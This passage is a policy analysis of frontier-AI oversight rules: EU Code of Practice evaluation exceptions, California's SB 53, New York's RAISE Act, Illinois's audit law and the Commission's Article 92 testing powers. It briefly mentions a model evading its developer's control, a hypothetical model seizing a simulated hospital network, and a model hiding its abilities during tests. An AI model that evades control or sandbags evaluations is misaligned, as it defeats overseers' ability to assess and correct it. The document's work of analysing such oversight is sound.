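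The drafters justify the exceptions in a recital on proportionality. They argue that scrutiny should match the risk and that developers "need not duplicate assessments" that are still appropriate. Making a developer hire several teams to test a weaker copy of a model they have already tested would occupy scarce evaluators who could be examining something new. The drafters also require the developer to justify each exception in its model report. Another recital calls for the whole chapter to be read in light of its purpose, which would make a sham search for evaluators hard to defend.

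This reply works fairly well for the first exception. A model that is clearly better than its predecessors at something dangerous can't qualify for the exception on that risk, and such models most need an outside check. The reference models from before July 2025 may never have had an independent evaluation, but by late 2026 a model no more capable than they were is well behind the frontier.

The second exception is more troubling because it has no limit on capability, so it could apply even to the most dangerous model anyone has built. A shortage of evaluators is most likely where the risk is new or the necessary expertise is rare. The AI Office's attempt to raise standards could worsen the shortage for a while, since fewer evaluators would pass a strict test of independence and more developers would fail to find one. But the Office now knows many organizations with experience in evaluation,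 and can ask a developer why none of them was suitable. The public will find it harder to judge whether the exception was justified, because the developer sends its justification to the AI Office and doesn't have to include it in the published summary.

Small companies get no special exemption from outside evaluation, but they can ask the AI Office for support or resources.

### A voluntary code with legal consequences

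Although the Code is voluntary, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

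Signing the Code does not guarantee that a developer complies with the Act, and Samwald and colleagues note that even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory that skipped outside evaluation without a valid exception would not automatically have broken the law, because the legal duties come from the Act. But it could no longer use the Code to show that its evaluations were good enough.

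A developer that doesn't sign the Code needs other evidence that it meets the same duties. It could argue that its own staff had tested the model as rigorously as outsiders would have, but the AI Office may be hard to persuade. In its account of the July 2026 workshop, the European Commission calls external evaluators "a key element" of assessing systemic risk. The Commission bases this on Article 55 as well as the Code, although Article 55 doesn't mention external evaluators. This reading would give the Office a reason to ask every developer about outside evaluation, including those that haven't signed.

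Under the AI Act, the Commission can give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a type of binding rule that the Commission adopts itself. The Decoder thought this would give the Code's external tests the force of law, but acknowledged that this was its own interpretation. The Commission still presents the Code as voluntary.

Developers have more time for models released before August 2025, which they must bring into compliance by 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

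### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. At least one early name, Accexible, is no longer on the European Commission's list. As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. They include Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other eleven are ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

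The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so the number of signatories matters less than it seems to. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the strongest public models, have all signed.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and so accepted the rules on outside evaluators. According to TechInformed, it criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach". xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

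Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Euronews (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan did not single out outside evaluation, but his criticism has some merit on that point, because the Act allows internal testing alone, while the Code normally requires outside evaluation as well. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration also objected and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

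No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, are not on the September 2026 list. If they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, the Act's duties apply to them as they do to Meta, and they will have to demonstrate compliance to the AI Office without relying on the Code.

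## September 2025 to March 2026: California and New York require disclosure, not audits

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed the narrower SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York rewrote its own Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act along the same lines in March 2026. Both laws make the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk and how much outsiders were involved, but neither requires outside evaluation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Of the three states, only Illinois also requires an audit.

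### The shared template

Both laws cover "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Both impose heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. In New York, the operation total includes any later training by the developer, and the revenue total includes the revenue of affiliated companies.

New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control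 of its developer or user. California uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The definition would cover an attack in which Kestrel, the imagined model from earlier sections, broke into a hospital network on its own and more than 50 patients died. It probably would not cover the same attack if a criminal directed Kestrel step by step, because a human would be supervising.

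A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. For smaller companies, the report covers only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

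Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. California allows 15 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, while New York allows 72 hours. New York's reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also send that office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

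Each state's attorney general enforces its law. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, while New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer can face a fine in New York for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, for making a materially false statement about risk, or for breaking its own framework.

### What a developer must say about outsiders

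Two clauses of the RAISE Act deal with outside evaluation. The safety framework must describe in detail the developer's approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The transparency report must summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Morrison Foerster finds that California's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to New York's.

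The first clause requires developers to describe the "extent" of third parties' involvement, which can be zero. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reads California's version this way, listing the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)". One could argue that the clause instead assumes every large developer uses third parties, since the same list includes "applying mitigations" and a regulator would hardly accept a framework that described no mitigations. Even if a court took this stricter view, neither clause specifies who the third party should be, what access it should get or how often it should return.

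Suppose Kestrel took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and its developer has $2 billion in revenue and wants no outsiders near the model. It would have to make two disclosures:

- In its safety framework, it could write: "Our own staff assess catastrophic risks and test our safeguards. We do not use third parties for this work."
- In Kestrel's transparency report, it would summarize its own tests and their results, and add: "No third-party evaluators were involved."

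Kestrel's developer could put the second statement in the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model. It would not have to explain its decision or publish the full test records. If its other disclosures met the legal requirements, neither state could fine it for testing Kestrel without outside evaluators. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would not have to mention outside evaluators at all.

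A developer that does use outside evaluators may not reveal much more. It could say they were "involved" whether they tested Kestrel for six weeks without its safeguards or spent two days with a customer account. Josephine Schwab, a researcher at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, objects in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that a developer satisfies the Act equally well with rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants", and that nobody has to show the regulator what the evaluators found.

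The laws do make voluntary promises enforceable. If Kestrel's developer promised in its framework to have outsiders test every new model and then skipped the test, the attorney general could seek a fine. A developer that promised nothing would not face that risk, which Schwab calls a perverse incentive to write undemanding frameworks. A developer could also remove a promise from its framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

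### How both states dropped an audit

California's legislators nearly required audits too. After the SB 1047 veto, experts convened by Newsom published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary to validate companies' claims. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee responded by adding annual third-party audits to SB 53 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow.

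California's bill lost its audit requirements over the summer. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended on 5 September, lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection among the main provisions, but no audits. The law firm ZwillGen confirms that the enacted law does not require audits.

The March 2025 State Senate text of New York's bill included a yearly compliance audit much like the one in SB 1047. An amended version of 3 June kept the audit, but the version that both chambers passed later that month did not.

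| Version of the RAISE Act | Annual outside audit | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Maximum fine on developers (first violation / later violations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | 5% / 15% of the computing cost of training its frontier models |
| Amended, 3 June 2025 | Yes | Yes | $10 million / $30 million |
| Passed June 2025, signed 19 December 2025 | No | Yes | $10 million / $30 million |
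| Amended, 27 March 2026 | No | No | $1 million / $3 million |

The reason for the deletion is not well documented. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reported that the audit requirement had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. California's experts published their call for independent verification only days after New York's legislators voted for a bill without it.

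Governor Kathy Hochul therefore did not remove the audit, but she weakened the bill in other ways. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms, objecting in her memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature finished passing the changes on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

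These amendments added the two disclosure clauses. The version passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did not require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. But it did require them to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and it let the attorney general demand a nearly complete copy of a developer's safety protocol. The amendments removed both provisions. Under the amended Act, a developer that removes sensitive passages from its published framework must keep the originals for five years, but officials have no express right to see them.

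### Does New York require an audit?

New York's RAISE Act does not require third-party audits, although several published accounts suggest that it does. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed them among the bill's requirements in June 2025, after the legislature had removed them. The article may have relied on the 3 June version. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written after Hochul signed the bill, also lists "audit" among developers' obligations. It gives the effective date as 1 July 2027, but the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly reports that the final law omits the audit.

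The RAISE Act does not require an audit. Neither the version that Hochul signed in December 2025 nor the amended Act contains the word "audit". The office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and may consider further "reporting or publication requirements", but a duty to hire an auditor would go far beyond that wording. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the Act, has since introduced a separate bill to add third-party verification, which would be unnecessary if the Act already required an audit.

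### The case for disclosure first

Mandatory disclosure has advantages over voluntary promises. New York's legislators found that the leading developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all provided consistent or sufficient information. A common format lets researchers compare companies and gives legislators evidence for stricter rules later. Mandatory disclosure also makes it risky for a company to lie about its safety practices. *Toward a Federal Framework* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks across state bills, though states still disagree on definitions and scope. Because New York copied California, a developer can write one framework for both states.

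The shortage of auditors is a good reason to delay an audit requirement, but a weaker reason to have none. California's committee had allowed for the shortage by setting a 2030 start date, more than four years away. With a fixed date, new audit firms would also have known when to expect customers.

The objection that auditing methods are immature is harder to answer. An auditor can check whether Kestrel's developer ran the tests it promised, but judging whether those were the right tests requires a standard. Schwab, who wants mandatory assessments, concedes that no authoritative standard exists for judging whether a framework is adequate. She would have the law require the assessment first and let the regulator write the criteria later. That could work, but early audits might reassure the public more than they should.

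CCIA, an association of technology companies, argues that an audit requirement would create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". Cost seems a weak objection, because New York's audit would have applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A $1 million audit would have added less than 1 percent to that. CCIA also maintains that the EU's Code of Practice lets developers choose internal assessments instead of external ones, but the Code allows that only under its two exceptions.

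### Relying on the developer's word

Under both laws, almost everything the public learns about a developer's safety work comes from the developer. Bommasani and colleagues drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding of smoking despite the available evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that outsiders cannot verify the commitments in a framework, and warns that without third-party verification California may enforce SB 53 only in "fairly egregious" cases.

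Suppose Kestrel's developer promises in its framework to monitor the model for hacking attempts, then switches the monitoring off for three months to save money. The developer could be fined for breaking its framework, but the attorney general is unlikely to find out unless an incident exposes the lapse or an employee reports it. SB 53 protects employees who report violations. New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act along with the audit requirement, though the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, said existing labour law covered most of the same conduct.

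New York's ban on misleading statements exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer whose tests badly underestimate Kestrel's hacking ability can therefore publish the wrong result without breaking the law. The exemption is fair to the developer, but it leaves in place an error that another team might have caught by running its own tests.

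Schwab supports the case for outside checks with examples from other industries. US regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Her example of the energy company Enron shows that hiring an outsider isn't enough, since its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from it. Schwab therefore wants an independent body to accredit assessors, and would let developers choose their own assessors only for a transitional period.

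Gounardes's bill would address only part of this concern. It defines a verifier as someone the developer engages to check that the developer follows its own framework, and excludes only the developer's affiliates. Such a verifier could discover that Kestrel's monitoring had been off for three months. But the developer would still choose the verifier, who would have no duty to test Kestrel.

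## July 2026: Illinois requires annual audits

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer complies with the law and its own safety framework. Legislators in California and New York had dropped similar audit requirements. Most of the act's other provisions, including its definition of catastrophic risk, follow the template that California and New York share.

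### Who needs an audit, and from when

The requirement applies to large frontier developers, with the same training computation and revenue thresholds as in New York. Revenue is measured over the previous calendar year and includes that of affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation counts as large. The news publisher CNHI named Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies the bill would cover.

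Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. If the developer of Kestrel, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, first passes $500 million in revenue during 2028, it qualifies at the start of 2029 and needs an auditor from 1 April 2029.

Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin. From then on, developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must register with the state. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts with the audits in 2028. Some accounts, including Cooley (2026) and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), give 2028 as the start of the whole law, but only the framework and audit requirements start then.

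A developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not specify what period it must cover. A developer that hired its first auditor in December 2028 could argue that it had complied, and the public might not see a report until well into 2029. By then the developer might have replaced the models it was selling when the duty began.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

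The developer picks its own auditor. The state does not license auditors or approve the choice, but the auditor must meet the Act's criteria for competence and independence.

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, but only if it has worked with such people before.

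To be independent, the auditor and the developer may not have a "financial interest" in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but whether and how much it pays may not depend on the result. For example, Kestrel's developer could not hire a firm that owned its shares, or promise a bonus for a clean report.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as one. A contract like that gives an auditor a strong reason to keep its client happy, as it did for Arthur Andersen at Enron. But a developer could argue that earning fees from a company is different from having an interest in it, and the Act expressly allows audit fees. On that reading, a firm could earn most of its income from Kestrel's developer and still audit it.

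A developer can also replace an auditor whose report it disliked, so an auditor that hopes for next year's contract may soften its findings even though the Act bans payment based on results. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the report to list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest they have, and describe how the auditor manages such conflicts. The Act sets no penalties for auditors, whereas California's SB 1047 would have let the state fine them up to $10 million.

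### What the auditor can see

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on company premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept limits on copying or taking notes.

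These limits make sense for a document that explains how to defeat Kestrel's safeguards, but applying them to everything could severely hamper an audit. An auditor can hardly compare 300 test records with the promises in a framework from memory, and would struggle to defend a disputed finding without copies of the evidence.

The Act mentions materials but not interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, argued that auditors need access to people above all. Some of what Illinois asks for is hard to establish from documents. An organization chart can show that Kestrel's developer has a head of safety, but not whether anyone listens to that person. An auditor could insist on interviews before signing the report, though the developer might then look for a less demanding auditor.

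Safety staff can also report violations of the Act, either anonymously inside the company or to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. For example, an engineer who knew that managers had hidden test records from the auditor could report it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting for whistleblowers among the features that distinguish the Illinois law.

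### What the audit covers

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to compliance with "the Act's obligations", which suggests all of them. DLA Piper (2026) says the audit covers only the section on safety frameworks. The Act's text supports DLA Piper's reading, because it requires the auditor to check compliance with "the requirements of this Section".

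Besides the framework, that section includes the transparency report for each new model, the regular summaries of risks from internal use that the developer sends to the state, and the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so if Kestrel's developer failed to tell the state about a serious incident, the auditor would have no duty to look for that failure. The auditor might still come across it, since the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

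The Act does not require the auditor to run new tests on a model. The audit comes closest to assessing the model itself when the auditor checks compliance with the ban on misleading statements. If internal tests showed that Kestrel took over a simulated hospital network in half of its attempts, and the company publicly called the risk of cyberattack negligible, an auditor could discover the contradiction from the records alone. If the tests were badly designed and missed this ability, the records would match the public statement, and the audit would probably miss it too.

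An auditor might sometimes have a reasonable argument for using the model. Suppose the developer promises in its framework that Kestrel's safeguards will block at least 99 percent of requests for help with hacking. The auditor could check this directly by trying some requests. But the developer could reply that its own test results are all that is "reasonably necessary", and the Act does not settle who would be right.

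### The report

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each, the rationale for it, and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior staff to carry out its duties and given them real power
- the people involved and their conflicts of interest
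- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material", so the auditor has to decide how serious a lapse must be to count as material. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a hacking test before each release and to monitor the model continuously afterwards. If the developer recorded one test a day late, an auditor could reasonably ignore it. Switching the monitoring off for three months would be a material deviation by almost any standard. It is harder to judge a developer that tested eleven new versions of Kestrel but skipped the twelfth because the changes seemed minor. One auditor might report substantial compliance and leave out the skipped test, while another might consider it a shortcut that the audit should expose.

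The assessment of internal controls could be the most informative part of the audit, because it covers how the company makes decisions as well as whether it kept a particular promise. Even if the company ran every promised test, an auditor might find that the head of safety could object to a launch but nobody had to record or answer the objection.

### Publication and redaction

Once the auditor delivers the report, the developer has 30 days to put a redacted copy on its website, along with a general summary. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act.

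The developer makes the redactions, and may remove only what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

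State officials can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply, which is a significant weakness. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general demand an unredacted audit report. In Illinois, if Kestrel's developer redacted two pages on its monitoring failures and called them a cybersecurity matter, the officials who might challenge that claim could not read the pages either. They could probably get them in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue. The Act exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some.

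### Penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's penalties for audit and framework violations, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Illinois penalises the same failures as New York, such as breaking a published framework, and also penalises failure to have an audit. Fines for large developers depend on severity and have the same caps as in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each repeat violation.

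These are small sums for the companies involved. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, and far less for the largest technology companies. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, skipping the first one would be cheaper than having it, not counting the damage to the company's reputation and the higher fine next time.

A bad report doesn't automatically lead to a fine or stop the developer from selling the model. But failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, so an auditor who documents such a failure gives the attorney general much of the evidence for a case. Under the California and New York laws, officials have to learn of one from an incident, an employee or their own investigation.

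The state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the Act, but only if it requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. A federal disclosure law without audits would not qualify, though Congress could still override the Illinois law.

### Passing with a weak framework

Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill and described its main limitation at the signing. He told Dougherty that a company could promise to do "A, B, C, and D", do all four, and have the evaluator confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world".

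Kestrel's developer might publish a framework that promises to run the hospital scenario 20 times before release, and to add safeguards if the model takes over the network in more than 18 attempts. Kestrel takes over the network in 12. The developer holds the review meeting its framework requires, notes that 12 is below the limit, and releases the model without extra safeguards. The auditor confirms from the records that all 20 attempts took place before the launch, and reads the minutes of the meeting. The developer has substantially complied, and the auditor has no duty to report that a limit of 18 is far too high.

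A more careful rival sets its limit at two attempts, adds strong safeguards when its model exceeds that limit, and promises to monitor customers' use around the clock. If a software fault interrupts the monitoring for a week, the rival's auditor may well report a material deviation. Someone who read only the two companies' summaries would conclude that the more careful company was more dangerous.

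The Act does little to prevent this. A framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. An auditor could object if a subject were missing, but a developer can meet the requirement by describing a poor approach. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) adds that several companies already make commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". Josephine Schwab criticizes New York's law for rewarding undemanding frameworks. Her criticism applies more strongly in Illinois, because an auditor makes it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise.

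Supporters of the law can reply that the audit is only part of the pressure on a developer. Anyone can read the framework and ask why the limit is 18 rather than two. The company can't simply claim to be much stricter in practice, because the audit shows what it actually did. It can't quietly loosen the limit either, since it must publish and justify any material change. The auditor also assesses internal controls, which can embarrass a company even if its framework is easy to satisfy. If the head of safety learned of Kestrel's 12 successful attacks only after the launch, the auditor could report that.

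This reply is somewhat persuasive, especially for companies that sell to banks, hospitals and governments, whose buyers may read the reports. But it holds only if the developer cares what those readers think and the redacted reports still contain useful information. Public criticism of a weak limit also works slowly and may come after the model is on sale. The audit is therefore likely to be much better at revealing that a developer broke its commitments than at getting it to strengthen weak ones.

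The NYU center, which supports the law, calls the accountability it brings "real, if modest" and urges other states to set standards for what makes a framework adequate. Wisor wants more outside evaluation of the models' risks and readiness for release. The Massachusetts Senate's bill would move toward such evaluation.

### How the bill passed

The bill passed the legislature in less than three weeks. On 11 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the whole text of an older bill that had stalled in April 2025. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. All five senators who voted against it were Republicans.

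The first version of the bill required an "independent audit" consistent with best practices but set no requirements for the auditor's expertise or financial independence. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, told a committee on 13 May that nothing in it would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, Capitol News Illinois reported. Edly-Allen filed a rewrite on 19 May, and Curran later signed on as a co-sponsor.

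The Illinois General Assembly's rewrite, also titled *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), contained the audit rules that became law. It addressed Curran's objection but made the audit results less revealing.

| | First version, 11 May | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's expertise | No specific test | Demonstrated competence |
| Financial ties | No specific rule | No financial interest on either side; no payment tied to results |
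| Failures the report must describe | Any the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
| What officials can see on request | The report, minus only what federal law requires the developer to redact | The report with all the redactions the Act allows |
| Deadline for publication | None | 30 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told senators in April that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could help create a "de facto national direction of travel". The two companies perhaps found the audit easier to accept because leading developers already publish safety frameworks, and the auditor would hold each developer to its own.

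The trade groups TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress objected. Ninia Linero of TechNet told the committee on 20 May, after the rewrite, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Another critic, quoted by Capitol News Illinois, said the audit violated the principle that three states would follow the same framework in the first year of such laws. New York's legislators had removed their own audit requirement in 2025. The NYU center attributes the removal to negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

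### Will there be auditors by 2028?

The opponents were right that the profession the law relies on barely exists. Nobody certifies auditors of frontier AI safety, and there are no settled auditing methods or safety standards. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where professional bodies have spent decades working out how to plan an audit, gather evidence and reach an opinion. An AI auditor can borrow some of their methods, such as checking a sample of records, but can't use them to determine how many missed safety tests amount to a material deviation.

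The NYU center calls the opponents' argument weak because it expects the delay until 2028 to give auditors enough time and the law itself to encourage firms to enter the field. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* put the time available at roughly a year and a half when the bill passed. A fixed date gives firms a reason to hire specialists, but the California committee that proposed audits in 2025 wanted to wait until 2030 to give the same industry time to grow.

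The center also points out that the audit is fairly modest. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even though experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safety. This is a good answer to much of Linero's objection, but it is less convincing for the assessment of internal controls, where an auditor has to judge whether senior staff have real authority and two competent firms could easily disagree.

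Few companies are large enough to need an audit, so a handful of capable firms could probably audit them all. But an auditor with only four or five possible clients can't easily afford to lose one.

Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the Illinois Act has no exception for a developer that searches for an outsider and finds none. Such a developer would violate the Act, though the attorney general could seek a small penalty, or none, if the search had been genuine. The lack of an exception removes an excuse that developers might abuse, but it also gives them a reason to hire any available firm, even one with barely enough experience to qualify.

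Illinois has not assigned anyone to write the missing standards. SB 1047 would have required a California agency to issue binding rules for auditors, while the Illinois Act leaves the profession to define "best practices". The NYU center suggests that the Illinois agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. California's September 2026 law on standards for independent verification organizations may also help, although Illinois auditors would not have to follow it. Without either, the first auditors will have to devise most of their methods themselves. They must describe those methods in their reports, and later auditors will probably copy them even if they are flawed.

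## July to December 2026: The European Commission can test models itself

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, test it, and fine a developer that refuses. By early December it had sent questions to more than 30 developers but had not announced any tests of its own.

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the power to test models itself, starting on 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August, sets out the practical details.

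### Two grounds for an evaluation

*Article 92*, on the European Commission's website, lets the AI Office evaluate a model on either of two grounds. One is to check whether the developer complies with the Act. The Office can do this for any general-purpose model, but only after it has found the information gathered under Article 91 insufficient. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and answers.

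The other ground is to investigate systemic risks, and it covers only models in the systemic-risk category. Here the Office doesn't have to ask for documents first. It can act "in particular" after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel that advises it. The words "in particular" mean that it can also act without an alert.

Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the imagined model from earlier sections, says that its staff tested the model's hacking ability and found little to worry about, but sends the AI Office only a one-page summary. The Office could request the full test records, then run its own evaluation if they were not enough to assess that ability. If security researchers instead published evidence that criminals were using Kestrel against hospitals, the Office could evaluate the model on the second ground without requesting the records first.

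In both cases the Office must consult the member states' representatives on the AI Board, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. Before the Commission requests access, the Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards, but the developer has no right to one. A dialogue could settle a simple question without testing, though the developer would also learn that an evaluation may be coming.

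The request for access must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and state the fines for refusing. The developer must then provide access.

### As much access as the developer's own staff

Article 92 mentions access through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's implementing regulation is much more specific and lets the Commission ask for access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

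The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Office would need little more than API access to find out whether Kestrel refuses disguised requests for help with hacking. It would have a better case for demanding the weights if it suspected that Kestrel was hiding its abilities during tests.

The Act names source code but not weights, and an implementing regulation can only fill in the details of a law, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission has gone further than the Act allows. The argument looks weak because the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad, but a lawsuit could still take up time.

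The Commission can specify how quickly the model must respond and how many requests it must handle, and the developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. Evaluators need many attempts to find rare failures. If Kestrel produces an attack once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who can make 5,000 attempts has a 99 percent chance of seeing it.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. The Code of Practice is also meant to keep test questions from developers, but it relies on the developers not to look at what their hired evaluators type.

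Companies also use the logs to notice theft. If someone copied Kestrel's weights during an evaluation with the logs switched off, the developer might have no record of it. The regulation deals with this risk mainly by requiring outside experts to follow appropriate security protocols, which the Commission must assess before it appoints them.

### Choosing independent experts

The AI Office can use its own staff for an evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider:

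- whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or other resources with a developer
- whether the expert has already carried out evaluations for the Commission
- any contracts the expert has had, over at least the previous 12 months, with the developer concerned or any other developer

The regulation requires the Commission to take these facts "into account", but none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission could still find an expert eligible who finished a small contract with Kestrel's developer eight months ago. This discretion could be important because many of the best evaluators have worked for developers. The list is still more concrete than the Code's ban on financial dependence.

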